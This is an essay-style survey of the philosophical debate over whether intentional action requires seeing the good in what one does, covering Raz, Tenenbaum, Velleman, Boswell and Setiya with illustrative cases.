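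A harder case is Johnny, a grown man who sits in the bath, announces that he is a fish and beats the water with his palm. He says he did it because that's what fish do, and he is puzzled by the suggestion that it had some value. Raz says that Johnny believes it had value anyway. If someone believes his brother is a bachelor, we can say he also believes his brother is unmarried, without looking for separate evidence. If the thesis is a truth about the concept of intention, we can attribute Johnny's belief in the same way. Raz admits that this presupposes the thesis, so it cannot be an argument for it. He adds that playing at being a fish is obviously fun, so there is a good that Johnny could have seen, and that nothing else explains what he did.

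Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, objects to attributions of this kind. If we are willing to infer what people value from what they want, our claims about their values no longer explain their wants. The thesis would then be safe from counterexamples, but we would learn very little from it.

### The exceptions Raz allows

Raz revises the thesis twice to deal with other examples. Ignatius puts a bomb on an airliner to destroy documents that incriminate him, and he is certain that everyone on board will die. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally, although he sees no reason to kill them and would have been just as happy with an empty plane. Raz therefore amends the first proposition so that the agent must see a reason either for what he does or for another action by which he knowingly does it. Ignatius meets this condition because he sees a reason to destroy the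 documents and knows that by destroying them he is killing the passengers.

Idle actions require a bigger change to the thesis. Raz says that someone deep in thought who runs a hand through her hair does so intentionally but for no reason at all. He therefore limits the thesis to actions done with what he calls an independent intention, which is one that a person can have while doing something else. For example, Raz can intend to fly to New York next week while he is eating or asleep. The thesis still covers giving a party, writing a novel and any other goal that somebody keeps over time.

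Even the revised thesis has exceptions. Jane, acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, takes a dress out of her wardrobe, puts it on, takes it off and puts it back. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, takes a tin of gherkins from a supermarket without paying. Both know what they are doing, and both deny that they saw any reason to do it. Unlike Johnny, they are right, because nothing in these actions suggests a good they might have seen, and hypnosis or illness explains what they did. But Raz thinks that actions can be intentional to different degrees. These are intentional only in some respects, because something outside the agent imposed the purpose and so the action is not completely her own. He had already given a similar account in *Engaging Reason* (1999) of expressive actions such as kicking a chair in anger, in which the agent has partly lost control.

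This explanation doesn't work for Jamie, who goes to look at a horrible accident outside his window. He could stay away, he can't help the injured, and he knows the sight will disgust him. He thinks he has no reason to look. Raz suggests that Jamie may not fully grasp what a reason is, since an urge might itself be a reason to satisfy it. People who can use a concept can also misuse it, so Raz thinks examples of misuse can't refute a claim about the concept.

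Raz accepts these exceptions, and thinks a theory of action that had none would probably have missed something important. But they matter if we want to use the thesis to show that some goals are impossible. Jane acts on purpose without seeing any good in what she does, so the claim has to be that nobody can act *fully* intentionally without seeing some good in the act. Her action can't fall short of this merely because her purpose came from outside, since parents and teachers give us many of our purposes. It presumably falls short because her purpose does not respond to anything else she thinks. Someone who carried out an implanted errand intelligently, and put it off when the house caught fire, would be a harder case for Raz than Jane is.

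### From reasons to value

In Raz's example, Jill kills Jim, and three explanations could all be true: she was jealous of him, she flew into a rage, and she wanted to inherit his money. Jealousy and rage might explain why she lost control and killed him by accident. Only her wish to inherit explains why she decided to kill him and did not resist the impulse.

Jill would probably say that nothing about the killing was good. But Raz points out that other considerations can compete with the money in her thinking. If she learned that she would never sleep again after killing him, she would hesitate, and she might give up the plan. Raz holds that a person who weighs one feature of an action against another is judging how important its good and bad features are.

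This is also Raz's best answer to Gosling, who imagines people who simply accept life and knowledge as goals and always put knowledge first. On Raz's view, putting knowledge first is already a judgement about the relative value of the two. Gosling could reply that these people merely have a rule about which goal to follow when both are at stake. He and Raz would then disagree about whether a creature could weigh its goals sensibly in new situations without any view of what was worth more.

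Another critic accepts that people act for what they believe to be reasons, but denies that they must also see any good in what they do. Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life. It would seem out of place to ask him whether there was any good in saving it, so perhaps he needs only the belief that he has a reason. Raz varies the case. If people were waiting to torture Ben and then kill him, he would have no reason to jump. If he could save his life only by betraying his colleagues, he would have a reason to do so but a stronger reason not to. To tell such cases apart, Ben must know what his reasons are and how they compare. Raz thinks that we distinguish reasons by the good they serve. An action that would save both a man's life and a beautiful picture does two kinds of good, so we have two reasons to do it.

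The critic might still say that "good" only means what we have reason to favour, as in the buck-passing account of value. Raz replies that we can see the value of survival or friendship before we ask whether anyone has a reason to bring them about.

### Gregory's reasons in place of goodness

Gregory thinks this argument misses the point even if Raz is right about value. The thesis concerns what agents believe, and people may not believe that reasons and value go together. Raz sets aside agents who are ignorant or confused about the concepts, but Gregory says Raz can't, because a claim about how people's beliefs limit what they want has to cover their confused beliefs too.

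Gregory therefore proposes that we want to do only what we believe we have a justifying reason to do. In an example he borrows from Jonathan Dancy, a father promises his children that if they do their homework, he will tie his right shoelace before his left on alternate days. The father may think he ought to tie the right lace first today and still see no value in doing so. This fits Gregory's view, because the father believes he has a reason. Raz could reply that keeping a promise is good in his broad sense, as voting on principle is. In cases like this, the dispute is largely about how broadly to use the word "good".

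We can wish for almost anything, but we can want to do only what we think we can do. Gregory's version explains this limit. Gregory argues that nobody has a reason to do the impossible, so if we want to do only what we think we have reason to do, we will not want to do what we believe is impossible. The original version doesn't explain the limit, because something can be good whether or not anyone could bring it about.

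His treatment of Johnny is less of an improvement. He says that Johnny believes he has a reason to play at being a fish, but that the reason is so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. Gregory admits in a note that a defender of the guise of the good could say the same. He also seems to infer Johnny's belief from what Johnny wants, which is what he objected to before.

The change also means that the thesis rules out fewer goals, because the agent need only think that something counts in favour of what he wants. Gregory thinks that someone can believe he has a reason to make things worse without seeing anything good in doing so.

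### Appearing good without a belief about goodness

Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, observe that most philosophers since Hume have taken desire to be essentially a state that moves us to act. Tenenbaum thinks that a desire also presents its object as good, but he denies that this requires a belief about goodness. He defends the attitude version of the thesis, which takes belief as its model, much as Anscombe compared wanting to judging. A woman who believes that the shop is open does not need a second belief that "the shop is open" is true. If she did, she would need a third belief about the second, and so on forever. Believing something, whatever it is, already involves taking it to be true. According to the attitude version, wanting or intending something likewise involves taking it to be good. If she wants to swim, she takes swimming to be good, although goodness is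 not part of what she wants.

In *Appearances of the Good* (2007), Tenenbaum argues that the good is the formal end of practical inquiry much as truth is the formal end of theoretical inquiry. On his account, desire corresponds to perceptual appearance, which we can accept or reject, as when a stick in water looks bent. To desire a thing is for it to appear good from a certain evaluative perspective. A second helping may appear good to a man as a lover of food and bad to him as someone worried about his heart. Intention corresponds to belief. Tenenbaum holds that the intention with which someone acts is his judgement of what is good, and that a perfectly rational agent's intentions would always fit his general conception of the good.

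Tenenbaum's handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, extends the parallel to reasoning and to success. A valid argument about facts preserves truth, and valid practical reasoning might similarly preserve goodness. We have knowledge when we believe something true and not by accident, and the practical counterpart would be doing something good, also not by accident.

Gregory supports one part of this parallel. If someone offers you money to believe that grass is blue, you can't do it. Nor can you make yourself want to eat a saucer of mud because someone will pay you for wanting to. If they paid you to eat it, you might want to, but then you would see something in favour of eating it. Velleman, who drew much the same distinction between the two versions, rejects the analogy with truth.

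Critics say that any such notion of the good makes the thesis either false or trivial. If "good" means pleasure, or any other particular thing, people plainly pursue other things too. If it means whatever we pursue, the thesis is trivial, as in Hobbes's version. Tenenbaum (2013) replies in his encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good* that a notion can be formal and still have consequences. Belief aims at truth, so we can criticise someone who believes things on poor evidence. If action aims at the good, we can likewise criticise someone who acts for bad reasons.

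But this comparison doesn't establish which ends can appear good. Belief aims at truth, yet people believe falsehoods of nearly every kind. If the parallel is strict, nearly anything might appear good to somebody. The thesis would need a further premise, such as Anscombe's limit on the forms of good, to exclude particular goals.

### What each version asks of the agent

On the content version, every intention comes with a belief about value. Critics say a toddler who reaches for a biscuit can't be expected to have such a belief. Raz replies that adults credit children with beliefs and concepts they don't yet fully have, and that this helps the children learn. He sets aside animals without concepts, because he thinks they have intentions under radically different conditions from ours. He adds that an agent can satisfy the thesis without the concept of goodness, so long as we can truly describe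 one of the agent's beliefs as a belief that the action has a good-making feature.

Toddlers are less of a problem for the attitude version. A child can take a biscuit to be good just by wanting it, even if she cannot yet think about goodness.

The two versions also differ about where practical reasoning ends. On the content version, it ends in a belief that some action is good, and the action comes afterwards. Anscombe objected that practical reasoning would then differ from other reasoning only in its topic, and that reasoning about mince pies could equally be called a special kind of reasoning. On the attitude version, practical reasoning can end in the action itself.

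A defender of the content version can ask what taking something to be good means, other than believing that it is good. Raz considers the suggestion that an agent merely treats a feature as good, and replies that someone could treat a feature as good while believing that it wasn't. Tenenbaum answers that we already need the idea of taking something to be so, because we use it to explain what belief is.

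### A desire that outlasts the agent's judgement

Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player may see nothing good in doing this. If his desire were a belief that it would be good in some way, he would be contradicting himself. This makes it hard to defend accounts like Davidson's, which comes close to identifying desires with evaluative judgements.

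Raz avoids the problem by limiting his thesis to intention. If the player doesn't intend to swing the racquet, there is nothing to explain. Tenenbaum replies that the thesis then can't explain the role of desires in our reasoning. Gregory adds that our intentions come from our desires, so if only intentions had to fit our beliefs about value, some desires could never move us to act, which he finds implausible.

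Tenenbaum compares the player's urge to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after we have measured them, and hitting the opponent can still appear good to the player after he has decided that it isn't.

This explains why the urge lasts, but it doesn't explain so well how a person can act on it. Nobody who has measured the lines would then bet that one was longer, yet people sometimes act on an urge they have judged worthless. Tenenbaum relies here on a distinction from Davidson. A person can judge, in the light of everything he has considered, that an action is bad and still, irrationally, judge it good without qualification when he acts. So if the player swings, he has judged that swinging is good, against his own considered view.

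In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz holds that someone who acts against his better judgement still believes there is something good about the action. For the player, that might be the relief of lashing out. Raz could instead say that rage weakened the player's control, and count the blow as an exception. Tenenbaum needs no exception, but he has to attribute to the player a judgement that the player would sincerely deny.

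### Function without awareness

Amir Saemi requires even less of the agent. He claims that practical attitudes such as desire and intention have the function of bringing about what is good, and that an agent can have them without having the concept of goodness. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood without having any concept of blood. Tenenbaum describes a related view held by Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin, on which a cat hunts mice because that is what cats naturally do, and hunting is good for it. Aquinas's sheep is like the cat when it runs from the wolf. Human beings differ because they have an idea of their own good and act on it.

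However, something can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. If Saemi is right, a desire that never led to anything good would presumably be defective, but not impossible.

Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, argues that accounts like Saemi's are not versions of the thesis, because the thesis requires that the good guide the agent *through* his awareness of it. Dispositions could steer an agent towards the good without his being aware of it, just as things we don't notice can affect our choices.

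### Boswell's dilemma for the attitude version

Boswell thinks the attitude version also fails to explain this awareness. He begins with the true story of a man called Dave, who says he had never considered suicide. One night Dave saw a car coming down a quiet street, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of it, so he did. The driver stopped just in time and demanded to know what Dave was doing. Dave could only say that he didn't know, and some twenty-five years later he still didn't.

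Kneeling seemed to Dave the thing to do, but he could see no point in it. Boswell concludes that an action makes sense to an agent only if the agent sees a specific kind of good in it, such as safety or revenge. Seeming good or right in general is not enough. Boswell uses this to answer Setiya, who objected that an action can remain baffling even when the agent thinks there is a reason for it.

The attitude version has a problem because it holds only that every desire presents its object as good, and Dave's impulse did that too. So desires must present their objects as good in particular ways, and Boswell considers two accounts of how they could.

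On one account, a craving presents a cake *as tasty*. If I believe that Steve is hairy, I attribute hairiness to Steve, whereas truth is a feature of what I believe. Tastiness is likewise a feature of the cake, so a craving that presents the cake as tasty has tastiness as part of its content. Anyone who accepts this account has moved to the content version.

On Tenenbaum's account, the kind of good an end appears to have lies in how the agent wants it. Sue, for example, throws stones at Ms S's boat because she enviously wants to damage it. Boswell objects that Sue may not know she is envious and may think only that Ms S needs taking down a peg. Her friends could then explain the stone-throwing by her envy, but she couldn't. Similarly, if Dave had learned in therapy that he knelt out of an unconscious fear of disappointing his father, he would have discovered a cause of his action but not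 a reason he had at the time. Tenenbaum might reply that the envy must be conscious, but Boswell asks what consciousness could add except more content.

Boswell also considers the reply that a desire presents an action as good simply by making the action rational. He thinks this would make the thesis trivial, because nearly everyone agrees that people who act for reasons have motives that make their actions rational. But his dilemma affects only those who defend the thesis because it explains how our actions make sense to us. Tenenbaum has another reason to defend it, the parallel with truth.

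An attitude theorist could also try to combine the two. The sweetness of the cake can be part of what someone thinks about, while her craving presents that sweetness as good. A kind of good would then be part of the content, as Boswell requires, without her thinking that it is good. This seems plausible for sweetness or warmth, but less so for honour, since it is hard to think of something as honourable without already thinking well of it.

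Boswell gives an example that challenges this reply. A woman spray-paints her left shoe to make it slightly heavier than the right one, and gives no further reason for wanting this. She wants the extra weight and has it in mind, just as the woman who wants cake has its sweetness in mind. The attitude theorist must either explain why sweetness can appear good in this way but a slightly heavier shoe can't, or accept that the shoe can appear good too.

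## Velleman's argument that wanting is not judging good

Raz and Tenenbaum disagree about whether goodness is part of what an agent believes or part of what it is to want or intend something, but they agree that someone who acts on purpose takes a favourable view of what he is doing. J. David Velleman rejects this in a 1992 paper also called *The Guise of the Good*. He complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he thinks it or its results are desirable. Velleman doubts that a capacity as general as agency could require such a narrow outlook, and he wants a theory with room for people who are silly, disaffected or satanic. Most of his argument, however, concerns ordinary desires and why philosophers came to think that wanting something means judging it good.

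### Two explanations of one action

Velleman traces the idea to two explanations of human action that seem not to fit together. He calls them the story of motivation and the story of rational guidance.

According to the story of motivation, a man looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him, and the desire and belief together cause him to look. Velleman points out that the contents of the desire and belief don't favour looking. If the man dreaded knowing the time, he could have the same two thoughts, "I know the time" and "looking at my watch will result in my knowing it", and they would cause him to avoid looking. He looks because his attitude towards knowing the time is favourable.

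According to the story of rational guidance, the man looks for a reason, which is something that counts in favour of an action. He acts for a reason only if he has grasped it and its force moves him. Velleman compares this to drawing a conclusion. If the shops close at five and it is now six, it follows that the shops are shut. Someone who merely supposes the premises can see just as well as someone who believes them that they support the conclusion.

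Each story could give part of the explanation of the same action. But philosophers have tended to treat each as complete, so they have had to reconcile the two. Noncognitivists, whose approach Velleman traces back at least to Hobbes, adapt rational guidance to fit motivation. On their view, a consideration justifies looking at the watch because it moves the man to look, given what he wants. Velleman objects that this reverses the commonsense view that reasons move people because they justify what people do. Other philosophers adapt motivation to fit rational guidance by treating a desire as a premise about what is good. Velleman thinks this is one of the main ways philosophers arrive at the guise-of-the-good thesis.

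### Davidson's stew and the infant objection

Velleman's main example is Davidson. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste, and Davidson looks for premises from which the cook could have reasoned his way to adding it. One premise is that sage will improve the taste. If the other is just what the cook wants to be true, "I improve the taste", nothing useful follows. "I want to improve the taste" doesn't help either, because it only describes his state of mind. Davidson's answer is that a desire is naturally expressed as an evaluation, such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". From this the cook can conclude that adding sage is desirable, so the desire that moves him also justifies his action, at least in his own eyes.

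Velleman replies with a dilemma. If wanting to improve the taste consists in accepting that it is desirable to do so, then nobody could want anything without the idea that things can be worth wanting. But small children want things long before they have this idea. They have to learn it, and Velleman asks how anyone could teach it to them except by disciplining desires they already have. For example, a child who had never wanted a biscuit could hardly learn that some biscuits aren't worth having.

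One could answer that small children can't act for reasons either, so a theory of acting for reasons need not cover them. Velleman replies in a note that this makes things worse for Davidson, who equates being moved by a desire with being guided by a reason. On Davidson's view, children who are too young to act for reasons could not be moved by desires either.

Suppose instead that the evaluative sentence only expresses the desire. Children can then have desires they couldn't put into words. But the cook could also add the sage without grasping that improving the taste was desirable. His desire would move him without giving him any justification he was aware of, and Davidson would not have shown that motivation amounts to rational guidance. Velleman suspects that Davidson felt this difficulty. Davidson writes in places that desires constitute value judgements, but he seems to avoid this claim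 when he discusses someone who wants to drink a can of paint.

Defenders of the thesis have since replied to the objection about infants. Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, describes Jennifer Hawkins's proposal that infants have "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing an object feels to them as if it makes sense. Tenenbaum once suggested that a child conceives of things as good if she moves in the right way from being attracted by something to settling on it, whatever concepts she has. His handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, adds that a desire might have evaluative content that doesn't require concepts. The infant objection is therefore not decisive, but on these replies, something's seeming good to an infant requires much less than her judging it good. If an infant's grab can feel right to her without any thought about what is good in it, it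 is harder to say which objects could *not* seem good in this way.

### Direction of fit

Velleman then gives his opponents a better theory than Davidson's. It relies on direction of fit, the difference between treating something as already so and treating it as something to be made so. Anscombe illustrated the difference with an inventory and a shopping list. Belief is like the inventory, which represents items as already on the shelves, and desire is like the shopping list, which can represent the same items as still to be bought.

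Perhaps to want something is to regard it as good only in the way that to believe something is to regard it as true. Velleman finds this attitude version of the thesis in the work of Dennis Stampe. It seems to escape both halves of Velleman's dilemma. The infant needs no concept of worth, and the cook does have a justification in mind, which lies in his regarding the better taste as something to be brought about.

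Velleman has no objection to saying that someone who wants a thing regards it as good, if this means only that they respond to it in a way that would be appropriate if it were good. He denies that regarding something as good in this sense is a judgement of its value. He remarks that treating someone like dirt involves no judgement about soil. A man may find his dinner indigestible just by having a cramp. Similarly, a person may want something without having any view about whether it is good.

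Velleman accepts that desires often give us reasons. The fact that a man wants to know the time may be a reason for him to look at his watch. But this desire can move him without his noticing that he has it, and then he isn't guided by that reason. So Velleman denies only that being moved by a desire is in itself a way of seeing a justification for acting.

### Belief, fantasy and desire

Velleman's argument centers on a comparison between belief and other attitudes that share its direction of fit. Philosophers usually explain direction of fit in terms of fault. If a belief and the world don't match, the belief is wrong, whereas if an intention and the world don't match, the world has to change. Velleman thinks this can't be right for every attitude. Suppose I assume, for the sake of argument, that a bridge is closed when it is open. I have made no mistake, even though I assumed that the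 bridge *is* closed, not that somebody should close it. So I can treat something as already so without trying to match the facts.

Belief, assumption and fantasy therefore all involve regarding something as true, but they differ in what makes us start and stop regarding it that way. A woman may daydream that she has won a prize for as long as the daydream pleases her, even after a letter announces another winner. She may assume that she has won for as long as this helps her plan her speech. But if she believes that she has won, her belief ought to change when she reads the letter. Velleman says that belief has truth as its constitutive aim, meaning that an attitude counts as belief partly because something regulates it to track the truth. The aim can belong to a person's cognitive faculties, which evolution may have shaped for the purpose, and she can have beliefs even if she is bad at finding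 the truth, for instance because she looks for it in scripture.

Velleman then argues that belief can justify other beliefs only because it has this aim. If I believe that it is raining and that rain floods the path, I am justified in believing that the path is flooded. If I only imagine that it is raining, I am not justified in believing anything about the path, or even in imagining that it is flooded. Yet in both cases I regard it as true that it is raining. Regarding something as true is therefore not enough to justify anything, and Velleman sees no reason why regarding something as good should be different.

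Desire would aim at the good if something regulated it to track what is good, as evidence regulates belief to track what is true. To find out whether anything does, Velleman compares desire with wishing and hoping, in which we also regard something as to be brought about. We can wish for things we know are impossible, but we can't desire them. A traveller may want to catch the last train, but once he knows it has gone, he can only wish he had caught it. Velleman concludes that desire aims at what is *attainable*, not at getting right whether the thing is worth bringing about, so it has the same power to justify action as fantasy, "that is, none at all". Orsi's *The Guise of the Good* reads him slightly differently, as holding that a desire aims at its own satisfaction, whether or not that would be good.

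Velleman returns to Anscombe's lists to make the point. A list headed "Things to buy" might contain what a household needs, or what somebody would buy after winning the lottery. But only a list written to keep track of what the household needs gives us grounds to buy the things on it.

### Is the claim about desire argued or asserted?

Velleman's carefully argued account of belief creates a difficulty for the attitude version. A defender can't get from "wanting is regarding as to be brought about" to "wanting is judging good" just by pointing to the parallel with truth, because fantasizing, like believing, involves regarding something as true. She has to show that desire has an aim like belief's.

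Velleman gives much less argument for his claim that desire has no such aim. He calls his own account a hypothesis but finds it clearly more plausible than its rival. He adds that only allegiance to the rival theory would tempt us to think that desire must track what is really to be brought about. This puts the burden of proof on his opponents without showing that they are wrong.

Velleman's comparison of desire with wishing doesn't show that we can want something without its seeming good to us, because it identifies only their differences and would miss anything they have in common. Someone who wishes he had caught the train may see as much good in catching it as he did when he still wanted to, so seeming good might be common to wishes, hopes and desires. Having one aim also doesn't stop desire from having another, since Velleman allows that a constitutive aim is only one of the conditions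 an attitude must meet. Gregory explains why we can't want what we think is impossible by saying that nobody has a reason to do the impossible, and this suits the guise-of-the-good thesis better than Velleman's explanation does.

Velleman's other argument is stronger. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because its own wording makes it false. We can assume it for the sake of argument, but only because assuming isn't an attempt to get the truth right. If desire were an attempt to get the good right, it would be equally impossible to want something *as* bad. Velleman thinks this is possible and that Milton's Satan does it. He says in a note that he need not show that any human being has such a desire, only that the concept of desire allows it. But defenders of the guise-of-the-good thesis take it to be a necessary truth, so they deny that such a desire is possible.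 The argument therefore depends on how convincing examples like Satan are.

Defenders could reply to those cases by drawing on another of Velleman's notes, where he suspects that beliefs and desires have no strict conditions and that an attitude counts as one by being enough like an ideal example. If so, a desire for something bad as such might be a defective desire, and the ideal desire could still aim at the good. Defenders would then have to explain why we can want something we see as bad when we can't believe something we see as false.

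Tenenbaum is in a better position than Davidson here because he compares desire with perceptual appearance. As the Müller-Lyer illusion shows, an appearance need not respond to evidence as a belief does. But appearances, unlike fantasies, normally give us some reason for belief. Velleman compares desire with belief, assumption and fantasy, but not with appearance. If a smoker still wants a cigarette after deciding that smoking is worthless, we cannot infer from this whether his desire is more like a daydream or more like an illusion.

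There is some reason, independent of any particular theory, to think that some desires track a kind of good. Thirst mostly follows the body's need for water, and people often lose their taste for a food that has made them ill. Velleman allows that evolution can give belief its aim, so he should presumably allow that it can give thirst one. But the good these desires track is the body's health, which is far narrower than the good that the thesis refers to, and plenty of desires don't track even that.

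Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, reports another test. It sounds paradoxical to say "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining", and Tenenbaum thinks it is similarly paradoxical to say "I desire to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them". The eye drops remark does sound odd, but the losing squash player could say "I want to hit him, and there is nothing good about it", and we would take this as an honest report of his state of mind. Nobody could honestly make the remark about rain. On this test, Velleman seems to be right that wanting does not commit us to a judgement as believing does.

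Even if Velleman is right about desire, Raz's version of the thesis survives, because it concerns only intention. Velleman recognises that someone could deny that desires are value judgements and still hold that an agent's *reason*, whatever it consists in, must present the action as good. His comparison between desire and fantasy does not answer this view, so his case against Raz rests on a separate argument about a man in despair who smashes crockery because doing so is worthless.

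### Self-understanding as the aim of action

Velleman still thinks action has a constitutive aim. He thinks the despairing man can care about doing what makes sense even though he no longer cares about the good. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 1996) develops this thought into a theory of action.

Velleman first argues that the good can't be the aim of action. Winning is the aim of every competitive game, but nobody can play a game knowing only that they have to win. They also need to know what counts as winning, such as checkmate in chess. Velleman calls winning a formal object and checkmate a substantive one. He thinks truth is a substantive aim, because we can explain what it is for a belief to be true without mentioning success in reasoning. If "good" means whatever an action aims at, it is only a formal object, like winning. If it means something more definite, then every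 action has to be well intentioned, and nobody can knowingly pursue what is bad. Tenenbaum thinks a formal notion of the good still lets us criticise people who act for bad reasons. Velleman's analogy suggests we can't do this until we know what counts as success in action, just as we can't criticise a chess player's moves without knowing about checkmate.

Velleman finds his alternative by comparing two ways of catching a glass. A child accidentally knocks a glass off a table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you have fully realised that it is falling. Later an older child picks up the glass and calls to you to catch it, and you do. Both movements are directed at the same goal, so having a goal can't be what makes the second catch an action in the full sense. You consciously control only the second catch. Your hand moves partly *because* you have already accepted that you are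 going to catch the glass, whereas the first time you just notice what your hand is doing.

To explain how accepting that you will catch a falling glass could move your hand, Velleman supposes that you have a standing inclination to be in conscious control of what you do. This inclination keeps you from acting until you have accepted that you will do some particular thing. Once you accept that you will catch the glass, catching it is what keeps you in control, so the same inclination now reinforces your desire to save the glass. Your acceptance thus helps to make itself true. Velleman calls the result directive knowledge and identifies it with intention. He therefore agrees with Raz that an intention is much like a belief, but he thinks it concerns what one is doing, not what is good about it.

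He gives a new account of reasons to fit this view. Your desire to save the glass is a motive that helps to move your hand, but your reason is your *awareness* of that desire, because this awareness lets you understand the movement as saving the glass. In 1996 Velleman calls the aim of action autonomy, but philosophers usually describe his view in terms of self-understanding. As Katsafanas summarises it, the agent aims at self-understanding in every action. This aim works in the background, as the aim of truth does when we form beliefs, and is not one of the purposes the agent has in view.

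On this theory, a person can pursue something that doesn't seem good to him. Anscombe's man with the green books knows that he is putting them on the roof. If he also knows that he wants them there, he seems to understand himself well enough to satisfy Velleman, even though he can't say what is desirable about having them there.

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2014), a collection named after his 1996 paper, Velleman argues that there can be reasons for acting only if something makes for success in action as such. The paper explains this with chess. A reason for sacrificing a pawn applies to every player, whatever his temperament, because anyone who stops trying to win or lose by the rules and just pushes the pieces around is no longer playing. Reasons for acting would likewise apply to everyone who acts. Katsafanas points out that chess has rules and clear criteria of success,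 so its built-in aim is no surprise, but it is much less clear how anyone could show that action has one.

Tenenbaum's handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, raises a different problem. A constitutive aim has to be one we pursue whenever we pursue anything, so someone who goes to buy shoes is also pursuing self-understanding. It also has to be a standard, so an action that doesn't achieve it falls short in some important way. But even if we can't avoid having an aim, we may not be obliged to care much about achieving it. Tenenbaum asks why I shouldn't give up a bit of self-understanding for a lot of money, if I can act intentionally and still understand myself less well than I might. David Enoch has pressed a more general objection to constitutive aims, but Tenenbaum's applies even to someone who is happy to be an agent.

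Suppose a shy man could earn a large fee by giving a speech. Public speaking is out of character for him, and he would understand himself better if he stayed at home. Yet it would be strange to say that he fails as an agent if he takes the money. Velleman could reply that the man knows he wants the money, so giving the speech makes sense to him. But if any strong desire can make an action intelligible in this way, the standard of intelligibility will rarely count against what an agent most wants to do.

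The good does not have this problem, which Tenenbaum counts as an advantage of the guise-of-the-good thesis. If the money is worth more than what the shy man gives up for it, then taking it is better, and he has not traded the good for anything else. But the good avoids the problem only because it includes everything that could be worth having. Velleman thinks this also makes it too formal to be the aim of action, since such an aim doesn't specify which things are worth having.

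## Setiya's argument that acting for a reason does not require thinking it good

Velleman still requires an agent who acts for reasons to care whether his action is justified or at least makes sense. Kieran Setiya drops this requirement too. Kirwin reports that Setiya finds it "perplexing" that Velleman attacks the guise of the good and then makes this concession. Setiya holds that someone can act for a reason without thinking that it supports his action in any sense. If Setiya is right, Gregory's version of the thesis, which replaces goodness with justifying reasons, fails along with the original.

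### What Setiya hopes to show

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya argues against a view he calls ethical rationalism. Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, describes it as the idea that we can understand good practical thinking apart from ethical virtue. The rationalist's best hope is to find the standards of practical thinking in the nature of action, as Velleman does with his comparison to chess. If acting were by nature an attempt to get something good, an action that achieved nothing good would fail as an action, whatever the agent cared about.

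In an interview with Richard Marshall, Setiya connects this to the question "Why be moral?" Someone who asks it may doubt whether justice and benevolence are virtues, as Callicles does in Plato's *Gorgias*. Setiya thinks this is a sensible question. Someone else may grant that they are virtues but ask why he should act as a good person would. Setiya thinks this second question makes sense only if we can derive a separate standard for action from the nature of agency. He argues that we can't, and concludes that the only standard for how to act is that of good character.

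According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Reasons without Rationalism*, rationalists either wrongly assume that we act under the guise of the good or rely on dubious views about intention and motivation. So Setiya needs to do more than refute the guise-of-the-good thesis, since a rationalist could try to base their view on some other aim, such as self-understanding, as Velleman does.

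### How we know what we are doing

Like Raz, Setiya accepts Anscombe's point that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and he stresses that they know it without observing themselves. If you realise that you are talking aloud as you type only because you hear your own voice, you aren't talking for a reason. He admits in the interview that there are tricky exceptions, but he thinks the claim captures something deep about ordinary action. A theory of intentional action should therefore explain why it is true.

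Setiya argued in 2007 that the guise-of-the-good thesis can't explain how people know what they are doing and why. Suppose a woman believes she has a good reason to phone her brother. She may still not phone him, or she may phone him for some other reason. So her belief that phoning him would be good can't be how she knows that she is phoning him, or why she is doing it.

Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, describes Setiya's alternative, in which taking something as one's reason means having a "desire-like belief" about why one is acting. For example, a woman might believe "I am phoning him because it's his birthday". This belief helps to move her to make the call. It also includes the thought that she is phoning him, so if she knows why she is doing it, she knows that she is doing it. She doesn't need a view about whether his birthday is a good reason.

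Orsi remarks that this makes acting for a reason at least as intellectually demanding as it is on the guise of the good. Setiya may therefore have some trouble with the toddler who reaches for a biscuit. If she is too young to believe that the biscuit is good, she may also be too young to have a belief that explains her own reaching.

Kirwin is inclined to think that Setiya, in his 2007 argument, expects the thesis to explain something it was never meant to explain. Raz, for example, could accept Setiya's account of how the woman knows she is phoning her brother and still hold that she sees some good in the call. So the argument shows at most that the thesis leaves part of intentional action unexplained, not that it is false. Setiya needs a further argument that agents can act without seeing any good in what they do, and he offers one in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010).

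### Explaining an action and justifying it

When we ask for someone's reason, we may want to know what he acted on or what there is to be said for his action. Setiya calls the first an explanatory reason. The second is a justifying reason, which philosophers often call a normative reason. In Kirwin's example, a man spends thousands of dollars on a new business card design to impress his horrible colleagues. We can say that impressing them was his reason and also that it was a ridiculous one.

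An explanatory reason must still be the agent's own. The man's troubled childhood may help explain why he craves approval, but it isn't his reason for buying the cards. It would be his reason for going to therapy if he went because of it.

Setiya's argument uses this distinction, and one can set it out in five steps:

1. Someone who acts intentionally knows, or at least believes, that he is doing a certain thing for a certain reason.
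2. The reason in this belief is an explanatory reason, the consideration on which he is acting.
3. A consideration can be someone's explanatory reason without justifying his action at all.
4. He can therefore believe that he is acting for that reason without believing that it justifies his action, and he is not being inconsistent.
5. He can therefore act intentionally without seeing anything in his reason that supports what he does.

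Setiya illustrates this with a man who runs out of his house in his underwear. The man knows that he is running outside because the house is on fire, so the fire is his explanatory reason. A questioner points out that his family is still inside, and that the fire is a reason to rush upstairs and rescue them. The man agrees, and says that he can't justify his action at all. He says the danger is not a reason for him to flee, although it is the reason for which he is fleeing. He has not contradicted himself, and he is still running outside on purpose. The guise-of-the-good thesis, however, implies that he must see something in favour of running.

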